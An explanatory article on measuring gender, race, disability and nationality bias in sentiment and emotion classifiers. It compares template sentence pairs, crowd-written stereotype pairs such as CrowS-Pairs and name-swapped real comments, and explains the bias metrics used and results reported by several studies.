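# Template sentences and real-world sentences as tests for bias in sentiment and emotion systems

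## What does a sentence pair measure?

Sentiment analysis systems classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. Emotion detection systems use finer categories, such as anger, fear, joy and sadness. Companies and researchers run both on product reviews and social media posts, and *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) lists mental health and hiring among the higher-stakes uses.

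Sentiment and emotion systems learn from text that people wrote, and they can pick up links between emotions and social groups from it. Researchers call such a link affective bias when it is systematic and the text does not justify it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, give the example of a customer-support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

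In the usual test for bias, a researcher runs two sentences through the system and compares the outputs. The sentences are identical except for the words that identify a person or group, such as "my son" and "my daughter". The two sentences form a sentence pair, and the swapped words are the identity terms. What the comparison shows depends on the kind of output, how the researcher combines the results from many pairs, and where the sentences came from.

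### What the systems give out

The input is a short text. The output is an emotion class, an intensity, or both.

The systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested gave only an intensity. Each took a tweet and one named emotion, such as anger, and returned a number from 0 (least angry) to 1 (most angry). Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, built systems that give both an emotion class and an intensity. They took four older language models (BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5) and trained each to choose between anger, fear, joy and sadness. The last layer of each system produces four numbers, one per emotion, that add up to 1. The emotion with the largest number is the class, and that number is the intensity. With scores of 0.5 for anger, 0.2 for fear, 0.1 for joy and 0.2 for sadness, the class is anger and the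 intensity is 0.5.

These two "intensities" measure slightly different things. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's systems learned from ratings of how strong the emotion in a tweet is. The number in Kadan and colleagues' systems is closer to confidence. "I am slightly annoyed" should get a low anger score from a system that rates strength, but could easily get 0.95 from one that chooses between four emotions, because none of the other three fits. So a difference of 0.05 may not mean the same thing in both studies.

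Some sentiment systems instead use a scale from -1 to +1, and Dorn and colleagues prompted large language models to list every emotion that applies, each with a strength from 1 to 3. The pair test works with all of these formats. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) had language models score template sentences for emotional intensity. For sentences with the word "displeasing", a model with 1.1 billion parameters gave 67.06 when the person was male and 43.49 when female, while a model with 8 billion gave 28.33 and 31.43.

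### From one pair to one number

In one pair from Kadan and colleagues, the output was joy at 0.700 for "He eventually wants to become a doctor" and joy at 0.506 for "She eventually wants to become a doctor." The class is the same, but the score difference, "she" minus "he", is -0.194. In another of their pairs, the class changed from joy for "Men know how to drive" to fear for "Women know how to drive."

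A change in scores can change the predicted class, because the class is the emotion with the largest score. When the top two scores are nearly equal, a shift of 0.01 can be enough, but the doctor sentence kept its class despite a shift of nearly 0.2. Counting only class changes therefore misses many score shifts, while comparing only scores does not show whether a user would notice a difference. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) recommends using at least one measure of each type.

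A single pair proves little, because the result may be a quirk of one word in one context. Researchers therefore test many pairs and always subtract in the same order, so that the sign of the difference means the same thing for every pair. Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtract the male score from the female score. Because a first name like "Amanda" has no natural male counterpart in the way that "my mom" has "my dad", they average the scores over all the female names in a given sentence, do the same for the male names, and treat the two averages as one pair.

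Write d₁, d₂, … dₙ for the score differences of n pairs. The obvious summary is their average:

mean signed score difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The alternative is to drop the signs first:

mean absolute score difference = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

Suppose four pairs give differences of +0.10, -0.10, +0.02 and -0.02. The signed mean is 0, and the absolute mean is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. Neither group scores higher on average, but changing the person moves the score by an average of 0.06. The absolute mean therefore also counts sensitivity that favours neither group, and because it can't go below zero, even small fluctuations in the scores push it up.

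Some of this variation in scores has nothing to do with groups, as tests with famous names show. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) reports a sentiment score of -0.10 for "I hate Katy Perry" and -0.40 for "I hate Taylor Swift", on a scale from -1 to +1. Both singers are women, so the gap is a defect but not gender bias.

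Differences in opposite directions cancel in real results too, so a signed mean near zero doesn't show that a system scores paired sentences alike. On the anger task, 12 of the 46 systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined showed no statistically significant difference between female and male sentences. Among those 12, the female sentence scored 0.042 higher on average in the pairs where it scored higher, and 0.043 lower in the pairs where it scored lower. For the 21 systems that gave significantly higher anger scores to female sentences, the corresponding figures were only 0.019 and 0.014. Most systems without a significant difference also did poorly at scoring tweets, the task they were built for.

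That is a reason to report both means. Only the signed mean shows which group gets the higher score, and a bias claim without a direction is hard to use. Of the 15 measures that Czarnowska and colleagues compared in their experiments, only two were signed.

A paired t-test gives the probability of a mean signed difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true mean difference were zero. For the four invented pairs above, the test statistic is exactly 0, and it would still be 0 if the same four values were repeated a thousand times. With enough pairs, even a tiny consistent difference will be statistically significant, so a significant result does not show that the difference is large.

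### Two measures for classes

When the output is a class there may be nothing to subtract, and the natural thing is to compare how often each group gets a given emotion:

class-rate ratio for an emotion = (rate in the group with the lower rate) / (rate in the group with the higher rate)

A group's rate is the share of its sentences that the system puts in a given emotion class. If the ratio of two groups' rates is 1, the groups are at parity. Kadan and colleagues call this measure demographic parity and treat any ratio below 0.80 as biased, which is a common cut-off.

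The four-fifths threshold comes from employment law. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) brought it into fairness research by generalising the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under that rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The regulation, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, makes allowance for numbers too small to be reliable, but this caveat is rarely mentioned when the threshold is cited. According to the National Law Review, the commission has since planned to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain the rule. The threshold is best read as a convention when applied to emotion labels, because assigning the label "joy" is not much like hiring someone and there is no particular reason why four-fifths should be the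 right line for it.

Ratios have their own problem when rates are very low or very high. If the system labels 2 of 100 sentences about one group as fear and 3 of 100 about the other, the ratio is 0.67 and the system fails because of one sentence. With 75 and 90 sentences, the ratio is 0.83 and the system passes, although the gap is 15 sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios can mislead for this reason unless the underlying rates are reported with them. A ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If five pairs go from joy to anger when a woman replaces a man, and five go from anger to joy, the ratio stays at 1.

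The last measure brings in the correct answer:

equal-opportunity gap for an emotion = (share of group A's sentences with that true emotion that the system recognises) - (the same share for group B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity for yes-or-no decisions. In lending, for example, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. A researcher can apply it to emotions by treating each one in turn as the "yes".

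Suppose a system classifies 100 sentences about men and the same 100 about women, with 20 angry sentences in each set. It labels 20 sentences in each set as angry. For men, it picks all 20 angry sentences, but for women, it picks 10 angry sentences and 10 calm ones. The class-rate ratio is a perfect 1 and misses this difference, while the equal-opportunity gap is 1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5. Equal rates can therefore conceal bad predictions for one group, which is one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity.

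Their other objection is that parity penalizes even a perfect predictor when the groups differ. This is less of a problem for sentence pairs than for loans. If the swap leaves the emotion unchanged, both groups have the same number of truly angry sentences by construction, so a perfect system scores 1. Ordinary unpaired text doesn't guarantee this, because tweets that mention one politician may be angrier than tweets that mention another.

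The equal-opportunity gap is also incomplete, because it doesn't count false positives. A system that recognises all real anger but also labels calm sentences about one group as angry has a gap of 0. Hardt and colleagues' stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates too.

### A change in the output is not the same as an error

People use "bias" for at least three things here, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

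A sentence pair can show that a system's output changes with the person mentioned. Testing for this doesn't require a ground-truth label (an agreed correct answer), because the test compares two outputs. It does require assuming that the correct answer is the same for both sentences. That assumption is usually safe for "my son" and "my daughter", but Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores.

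Score differences alone cannot show whether a system errs more often when a sentence mentions one group. Suppose "My son feels furious" gets 0.9 for anger and "My daughter feels furious" gets 0.7. The system may be overrating the first sentence, underrating the second, or both. If it classes both sentences as joy with the same score, the difference is 0 but both answers are wrong. Comparing error rates therefore requires correct labels, and someone has to supply them for sentences that only imply an emotion.

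A system may also err more often on text *written by* one group. Swapping "my son" for "my daughter" does not test for this, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad explicitly leave it out of their study. Dorn and colleagues tested it with 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them dense with features of African American Vernacular English. The correct labels for that half came only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and in 60% of those in African American Vernacular English. The exact rates are uncertain because only three annotators labeled the dialect tweets, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 35 percentage points.

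The same study shows the trouble with ratios. GPT-4o-mini looks worse than SpanEmo by the ratio of false positive rates for anger (2.8 against 2.3). But its false positive rate averaged only 0.12, against 0.37 for SpanEmo, and SpanEmo had the largest absolute gap of the models compared.

### Where the sentences come from

The pairs come from three sources. One is the template sentence, a fixed frame with blanks that a researcher fills from word lists. For example, "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" are a pair from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's Equity Evaluation Corpus.

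A crowd-written sentence is one that a paid contributor wrote for a test set. Kadan and colleagues adapted a collection of these sentences about stereotypes into pairs such as "African American people are very ambitious as a whole" and the same sentence with "European American".

Found sentences come from text that someone wrote for another purpose. Prabhakaran and colleagues collected online comments containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each name from a list. In an invented example, "I can't believe she got away with it again" would become "I can't believe Rihanna got away with it again".

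In a template, the researcher chose the emotion word, so the correct emotion is known in advance and swapping "son" for "daughter" doesn't change it. But a system can get "devastated" right while hardly using the rest of the sentence, and few people write sentences like these. Crowd-written sentences are more varied and often leave the reader to infer the emotion, so they don't come with a correct emotion label. People also wrote them on request, in this case to express stereotypes. Found sentences are closest to what a deployed system processes, but they are also the hardest in which to swap one person for another cleanly, because the rest of a real comment may only make sense about the original person.

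Whether a model counts as biased can depend on which kind of sentence pair is used to test it. When Kadan and colleagues compared European American and African American sentences using their BERT system, the class-rate ratio for fear was 0.961 on the template pairs from the Equity Evaluation Corpus and 0.743 on the crowd-written pairs. By the usual 0.80 threshold, the model is biased only on the crowd-written pairs. The mean absolute score difference also rose, from 0.049 on the template pairs to 0.109 on the crowd-written ones. For anger, the ratio was almost exactly 1 on both sets.

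## How are template pairs made, and what did they find?

Much of the later work copies or extends the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a template set that Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote for a 2018 competition on detecting emotion in tweets. Its 8,640 English sentences are all built from eleven templates and a few short word lists.

### From eleven templates to 8,640 sentences

Every template has a blank for a person, and seven also have a blank for an emotion word. The word describes a feeling in four of those seven, as in "[person] made me feel [angry]", and an event in the other three, as in "The conversation with [person] was [irritating]". The remaining four templates are neutral, such as "I saw [person] in the market."

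Sixty terms can fill the person blank. Twenty are pronouns and noun phrases that form ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other 40 are first names, ten each for African American women (Latisha), African American men (Jerome), European American women (Katie) and European American men (Josh). The emotion words come from Roget's Thesaurus and range in strength from "annoyed" to "enraged". Each of the four emotions (anger, fear, joy and sadness) has five feeling words and five event words, so a template with an emotion blank takes 20 words.

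7 templates × 60 person terms × 20 emotion words = 8,400 sentences

4 templates × 60 person terms = 240 sentences

The templates produce 8,640 sentences in total. Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked the sentences by hand for grammar, changing "she" to "her" where the person is the object.

The number of comparisons is much smaller. Keeping the template and the emotion word fixed and changing only the person gives 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 contexts, and each person term appears once in every context. For gender, each context gives ten direct comparisons from the noun phrases and one between the averages for the 20 female and the 20 male names, for a total of 11 × 144 = 1,584. For race, only the names can be used, because a noun phrase such as "my aunt" could refer to someone of any race. Each context therefore gives one comparison, between the averages for the 20 African American and the 20 European American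 names, for a total of 144.

Averaging keeps one unusual name from deciding the result, since each name counts for only a twentieth of its group's score. It also reduces 5,760 sentences with names to 144 numbers. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023), an early version of Kadan and colleagues' study, divides the same material differently. It takes 2,800 race pairs from the sentences with emotion words, the number produced by matching the names one to one.

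### The 2018 competition

Fifty teams made 219 submissions to five tasks. Four tasks were to predict the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness in a tweet, and the fifth was to predict valence, or how positive the tweet is. A team that entered all five tasks counts five times, so some of the 219 systems are related.

The teams did not know the corpus was a test for bias, so they could not tune their systems to pass it. The organisers gave it to them as an extra test set of unknown origin, told them to run the same final system on it as on the tweets, and explained its purpose only after the competition.

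Kiritchenko and Mohammad then ran two paired t-tests on each submission, one for gender and one for race, for a total of 438 tests. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 22 of these would be significant by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore divided the threshold by 438, which lowered it to about 0.0001. The table shows how many submissions had a significant difference in each direction.

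| Task | Female higher | Male higher | No significant gender difference | African American higher | European American higher | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

About 75% of submissions on each emotion and 86% on valence gave significantly different scores to sentences about women and sentences about men. Sentences about women tended to get higher scores for anger, joy and valence, and sentences about men got higher scores for fear. Sadness was almost evenly split. The race results were more lopsided, with most submissions giving higher scores for anger, fear and sadness to sentences with African American names, and higher scores for joy and valence to sentences with European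 American names.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that these directions match common stereotypes, including that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The race pattern supports this reading better than the gender pattern does. In "My husband feels terrified" the man is afraid, while in "My husband made me feel terrified" he frightens someone else. The published totals combine both kinds of template, so they can't show whether the systems linked men with being afraid or with being frightening, though the corpus would allow separate counts.

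The differences were small. Among submissions with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average includes only pairs whose scores differed in one direction, so the signed mean is smaller. The largest gap for any single pair was 0.34. For race, the average gaps were 0.012 or less, but 186 of the 219 submissions showed a significant difference, compared with 167 for gender.

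Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that bias was more widespread for race than for gender. The test results fit that conclusion, but the race test was more sensitive, which may explain part of the difference. A t-test responds to how consistent a difference is as well as to its size, and the race test averaged over 20 names on each side. This removes much of the scatter that single noun phrases like "my girlfriend" leave in the gender test.

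They did not establish where the bias came from, but the results of their baseline system suggest a possible source. The baseline learned only from the single words in the competition's training tweets, without the word lists and pre-trained components that many teams added. Its race differences were tiny, and on four of the five tasks they were in the opposite direction from those of most submissions. It gave European American names slightly higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and African American names slightly higher valence. It agreed with the majority only on joy. If the tweets alone had caused the common pattern, the baseline should have shown it too. The added resources are a more likely source, though one baseline is weak evidence.

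### Newer systems on the same sentences

Typical entries in 2018 combined emotion word lists with support vector machines or LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Few people would build a system that way today, so the 2018 percentages don't measure the rate of bias in current systems.

Researchers still use the sentences. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) ran them through 14 widely downloaded sentiment models. They counted a test case as failed if the label changed with the person or the score moved by more than 0.2. On average, a model failed 4.7% of the gender cases and 7.2% of the race cases. These figures can't be compared with the 2018 ones to measure progress, because a shift of 0.2 is almost seven times the largest average gap from 2018. They do show that large shifts still happened in a minority of cases, in models that people use without further training.

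*No LLM is Free From Bias* used the corpus to test four language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for 2025. It reports marginally higher intensities for female terms in all four, although the smallest model's scores for "displeasing", quoted earlier, were much higher for male terms. The results for race varied by model. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model gave higher intensities to European American names, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5 gave slightly higher ones to African American names for every emotion. Llama 3.1 gave African American names more anger and fear but less joy and sadness. These models do not show the near-uniform race pattern of 2018, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

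### Why researchers use templates

The main advantage of template pairs is control. Only the identity term changes within a pair, so it must be the cause of any difference in a system's output. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) explains that the template also determines the emotion label of every sentence in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. However, the label gives only the type of emotion. A sentence with "furious" in it certainly expresses anger, but nobody has rated whether its intensity is 0.8 or 0.9.

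Templates also put each of the 60 person terms in the same 144 contexts, so no group has sadder sentences than another. That imbalance easily occurs in text from the internet.

Template pairs are also easy to make, since adding one name produces 144 new sentences with no writing. Algorithmic Bias Lab's *The Expanded Equity Corpus* is code that lets testers add gender-neutral pronouns and names from other ethnic groups. Because the sentences never change, anyone can repeat the test on a new system years later, as the studies from 2025 did.

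### BITS and disability

The Equity Evaluation Corpus covers two genders and two racial groups. The Bias Identification Test in Sentiments (BITS), which Venkit and Wilson introduced in 2021 to test for bias against people with disabilities, covers more groups. Its repository holds 2,896 sentences in separate parts for disability, race and gender. The gender part has 120 sentences for each of three groups, including non-binary people. The race part adds American Indian, Asian and Latino people, but it is small. When *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* used the set to test emotion models, it found only 72 pairs for comparing African Americans with European Americans.

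The main results so far concern disability. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, used a version with ten templates, half of them neutral ("I have a [group] friend") and half with an emotion or event word ("My [group] friend made me feel [word]"). They filled the group blank from four lists of five terms each:

- clinical terms for disabilities, such as "visual impairment"
- everyday terms, such as "blind" and "deaf"
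- terms for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical"
- common adjectives, such as "new" and "big"

This version has 1,920 sentences, of which 420 are controls with no group term. It compares sentences with and without a term, such as "I have a deaf friend" and "I have a friend", whereas the Equity Evaluation Corpus swaps one term for another. The table shows how much each kind of term changed the average score of four sentiment tools.

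| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | -0.25 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.00 | -0.04 |
| Google Cloud | -0.04 | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| DistilBERT | -0.13 | -0.15 | -0.06 | -0.05 |

The two largest drops are far bigger than the average gender and race gaps of 2018. VADER and TextBlob score text from -1 to +1, so a drop of 0.21 or 0.25 is more than a tenth of the range. In one of the study's examples, TextBlob gave 0.00 to "My neighbour is a tall person" and -0.50 when "tall" was replaced with "blind".

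VADER and TextBlob fail on opposite lists. VADER probably fails on the clinical list because it looks words up in a sentiment dictionary, and that list contains "disorder", "deficit" and "loss", which are negative in most other settings. Whether a tool like this looks biased depends heavily on which five terms the tester picks.

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools have a significant bias against people with disabilities. Their results support this for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT. The evidence against Google's tool is much weaker, because clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04 while ordinary adjectives lowered it by 0.05. It is also unclear what score some sentences should get. Mentioning that a friend is deaf should not make a sentence negative, but one of the clinical terms is "depression", and a reader might reasonably find a sentence about a friend with depression sadder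 than one that just mentions a friend.

### Template sets in other languages

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) adapted the Equity Evaluation Corpus to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish. Working out the process with native speakers took about a week, and translation took about four hours per language. They then reviewed 200 examples in each language, made corrections and repeated the review.

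Filling in templates is harder in languages with more agreement rules. In German, the inserted words must have the right gender and case, and Spanish adjectives change with the gender of the person. Spanish also expresses some emotions with "to be" and others with "to have", so one template doesn't fit every emotion word. The Chinese templates required no agreement rules, but a literal translation of "found himself in an irritating situation" would have sounded odd, so the translators used a plainer construction.

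The resulting sets are similar in size to the English one. The gender sets range from 3,200 items in German to 4,928 in Chinese, and the race or immigration sets range from 2,004 in Japanese to 6,360 in Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call these items pairs. But their English figures of 2,880 and 5,760 exactly match the numbers of *sentences* with noun phrases (20 × 144) and with names (40 × 144), so there are probably fewer pairs.

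They tested systems that rate product reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Some were simple word-counting models, and others started from BERT, a language model trained on a lot of text. The simple models had the most bias in every language, though the bias was sometimes against men. Swapping in an immigrant group made the simple German model's ratings jump from very positive to very negative, while the German BERT model's ratings more often moved from neutral to negative. Systems in the other languages were generally more biased than the English ones.

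The pre-trained models showed less bias in total than the simple models, but the simple models were also much worse at the task. In Japanese, the simple model scored 0.38 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the BERT model scored 0.62. Some of the difference in bias may reflect how much worse the simple models were overall.

When a language has few labelled reviews, developers often take a model pre-trained on many languages, train it on English reviews and apply it directly to the other language. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) tested such systems with the same sentences in a follow-up, *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*. They found that these systems had as much bias as single-language systems or more, and that racial bias was much more common than gender bias. For scale, they convert the 3% gap from the 2018 competition to 0.12 on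 their own range, which is equivalent to taking one point off 12 of every 100 reviews that mention a minority group.

They also found that when they trained the same model several times from different random starting points, its accuracy on reviews barely changed, but its measured bias varied substantially. A template result from a single training run may therefore partly reflect luck. To address this, they trained each model five times and took a majority vote.

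### What eleven templates leave out

Some weaknesses of the Equity Evaluation Corpus are clear from its text alone. Kardkovács and colleagues count only 135 distinct words and symbols in it, and an average of about seven words per sentence. It uses eleven sentence shapes, and each sentence makes one simple statement. None contains sarcasm, a change of mood or a second person with a different emotion. A system could give "My sister feels miserable" and "My brother feels miserable" the same score but still treat women and men differently in a long complaint about a hospital visit, and the corpus would not reveal it. The wording of a template can also affect the result, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise testing several paraphrases.

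The most serious weakness in the race comparison is its reliance on first names. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, review the evidence that names are a poor guide to identity. Black and white parents in the United States choose many of the same names, and tools that guess race from names misclassify people who identify as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time. This matters less for a template test, which only requires names that people associate with a group, whatever the race of the people who have those names. Gautam and colleagues accept that some names serve this purpose better than others.

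The bigger problem is that names also carry information about class, age and place of birth, and some are much rarer in text than others. Language models split rare words into pieces, so BERT may process a common name like "Nancy" whole but a rarer one in pieces. White men's names are the most likely to stay whole.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether splitting a name into pieces matters by itself. They put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which wrong answers each name made a BERT model more likely to choose. From those records alone, they could usually distinguish groups of names that matched in race and gender but differed in the number of pieces, as well as groups that differed in race but had the same number of pieces. Race and the number of pieces therefore each had a separate effect. The results were weaker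 for two other models, and the task was not sentiment analysis.

The Equity Evaluation Corpus has two lists of 20 names associated with different races, and Nichelle and Nancy are both among them. Averaging over each list cancels the quirks of individual names, but not something that most names on one list share, such as being rare. A score gap between the lists may therefore come from race, rarity or both. The score is equally unfair to a person called Nichelle either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the system.

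Replacing names with explicit group terms avoids part of this problem, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did so in German and Japanese. Their German pairs compare "the Turk" with "him", because writers rarely mention that someone belongs to the majority. The pair then differs in more than ethnicity, since only one sentence draws attention to the person's origin.

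## How are pairs made from sentences that people wrote?

Paid crowd contributors write both sentences of a pair. When a sentence comes from existing text, a tester creates the second sentence by replacing the person mentioned with someone else.

### Pairs written on request

The best-known crowd-written set is CrowS-Pairs, short for Crowdsourced Stereotype Pairs. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia, Vania and colleagues hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker wrote a sentence that expressed or went against a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. The worker then copied the sentence, changing only the words that identified the group, to make it about an advantaged group. In one pair, "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" becomes "People who live in mansions are alcoholics."

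Workers short of ideas could start from a line of fiction or the opening of a short story. All workers got a $1 bonus for every four pairs that covered four categories of bias. Pilot runs had shown that the bonus was essential for getting pairs in all nine categories: race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status.

Five other workers then checked each pair. A pair passed if at least three of the six people, including the writer, agreed that one sentence was more stereotypical and that only the group words differed. This check is not very strict, since a pair would pass 23% of the time if people answered at random. Of the 2,000 pairs that workers wrote, 1,508 were included in the set. About a third concern race, and about 15% go against a stereotype.

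Nangia and colleagues tested language models before they were trained for a task like sentiment analysis. For each sentence in a pair, they hid the words it shared with the other sentence, one at a time, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words. They never hid the words that differed, so a sentence didn't get a higher total just because a name like "John" is more common than one like "Shaniqua". BERT gave the more stereotypical sentence the higher total in 60.5% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

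An emotion test doesn't need this procedure, because the tester can run both sentences through the system, as Kadan and colleagues did with an edited version of the set.

### Only 3% without a fault

Nangia and colleagues had workers recheck 100 of the finished pairs, and 80 passed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked a random sample of 100 pairs against their own list of faults and estimated that only 3% of the set was free of all of them. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Ignoring basic faults, such as typos and extra changes within a pair, raises the estimate only to 7%.

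The list is strict because it concerns whether a pair measures stereotyping, and some of the faults hardly matter for a sentiment test. In one pair, an Italian or a Californian estate agent cheats a woman. Blodgett and colleagues object that the pair doesn't capture any social inequality between the two groups. A sentiment system should still give both sentences the same score, so the pair works for that purpose. Other faults are harder to excuse:

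- Several things change at once. "He is Asian and nerdy" became "She is white and outgoing", which changes race, gender and personality.
- The two groups are not comparable. Workers changed "poor" to "white" 18 times and "mentally ill" to "white" 7 times.
- One sentence contradicts itself, as in "Vince was rich so he had very little money."
- One sentence denies what the other asserts. A worker paired the claim that Black people will steal anything with the claim that they won't.

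In all these cases, a fair system could score the two sentences differently. The share of pairs that suit a sentiment test is therefore probably well above 3%, but the set needs editing before it is used in such a test. The creators now warn in the *CrowS-Pairs* repository that the set may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. Researchers still use it to measure that bias, as in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025).

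*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) argues that better sentences would not be enough, because the original scoring method lacks control pairs. Its Slovak set comes in groups of four, along the lines of "Women are weak", "Women are strong", "Men are weak" and "Men are strong". Emotion testers could borrow this design. If changing "men" to "women" lowers the sentiment score equally for "weak" and "strong", the system is reacting to the group. If the score falls only for "weak", the stereotype matters too.

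### Two rounds of repair

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*, made the first repair while translating the set into French. They found 150 faulty pairs and also released a revised English version. In 22 pairs, the wording differed for no reason. In 64, an extra change altered the meaning, as when "Women always get into situations" was paired with "Men don't always get into situations." In the other 64, the two sentences named different kinds of group. For example, Bob "was denied because he was poor" in one sentence and because he was white in the other, so the researchers changed "white" to "rich".

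The scores of English language models changed little after this revision. An emotion test that uses the mean score difference could be more sensitive to the same faults. The original measure only counts which sentence in each pair scores higher, so one bad pair among 1,508 can change it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A mean score difference also depends on how far apart the two scores are, and replacing "poor" with "white" could produce a large gap.

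Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024) used a more literal rule in *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary*. They looked for every pair that differed in more than one token (roughly, a word), found 275 in English and corrected 272. Some of the corrected pairs had no real error, only a group name several words long. In one pair, Fred was upset about attending "a wedding of two women" or "a wedding of a man and a woman", which were changed to "a lesbian wedding" and "a straight wedding". The corrected sentences differ by one word, but few people would write "a straight wedding".

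The two repairs would cover at most 425 pairs, or 28% of the set, even if no pair received both. Many of the pairs that Blodgett and colleagues would reject therefore remain.

### Swapping a name into a found sentence

The second method uses existing text similar to what the system will process in use, so nobody has to write new sentences. The tester finds sentences that mention a person and replaces that mention with each name on a list. Any two versions of the same sentence form a pair.

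Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments of at most 50 words from each of four sources: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. They replaced pronouns in the comments with the names of controversial public figures, whom they chose by how often people edit their Wikipedia pages. They did not replace existing names because comments that already name someone may carry traces of that person's culture or background.

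The range for each comment is the highest score that any name produced minus the lowest. Averaged over all comments from a source, this range was 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment model and just over 0.10 for a model that scores toxicity. The toxicity scale runs from 0 to 1 and the sentiment scale is twice as wide, so the average ranges cover 18% to 21% of the sentiment scale and 10% to 12% of the toxicity scale. The sentiment model is still more sensitive to the choice of name, but by a factor of less than two.

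These ranges reflect only the extreme scores, and adding names to the list can widen a range but never narrow it. The standard deviation of the sentiment scores within a comment was much smaller, at 0.07 to 0.08. A wide range also does not mean that the same names always score badly. On Reddit, the average effect of a name on toxicity ran from a drop of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03. This spread of about 0.05 is half the average range within a single comment, and the rest depends on how a particular name combines with a particular comment.

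Prabhakaran and colleagues also estimate that replacing the pronoun with a name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments that the model classifies as toxic, depending on the cut-off for "toxic".

### Names from different countries

Tests with the names of controversial celebrities show that a model reacts to names, but they provide little evidence about how it treats groups. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, used ordinary names. They took 8,891 random English tweets and ran named entity recognition software, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. They then replaced each person's name with a common name of the same gender from a given country, making 50 versions of each tweet per country. They had introduced this method in *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?* (2024), where they also applied it to tweets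 in other languages.

They tested four classifiers that anyone can download, including a sentiment model with more than four million downloads a month. The table covers five of the 15 countries they report and shows how the number of tweets in each class changed compared with the original tweets.

| Names from | Anger | Optimism | Sadness | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
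| United Kingdom | +2.7% | +0.6% | +6.4% | +5.4% | -4.6% |
| India | +8.7% | -6.1% | +5.0% | +7.9% | -4.4% |
| Poland | -2.4% | -13.7% | +5.1% | +3.4% | -6.3% |
| Turkey | +4.8% | -11.9% | +1.7% | +6.8% | -4.7% |
| Morocco | +60.3% | -33.2% | -17.4% | +4.2% | -5.2% |

These are relative changes. For every 100 tweets that the emotion model labelled as angry in their original form, it labelled about 160 as angry in the versions with Moroccan names.

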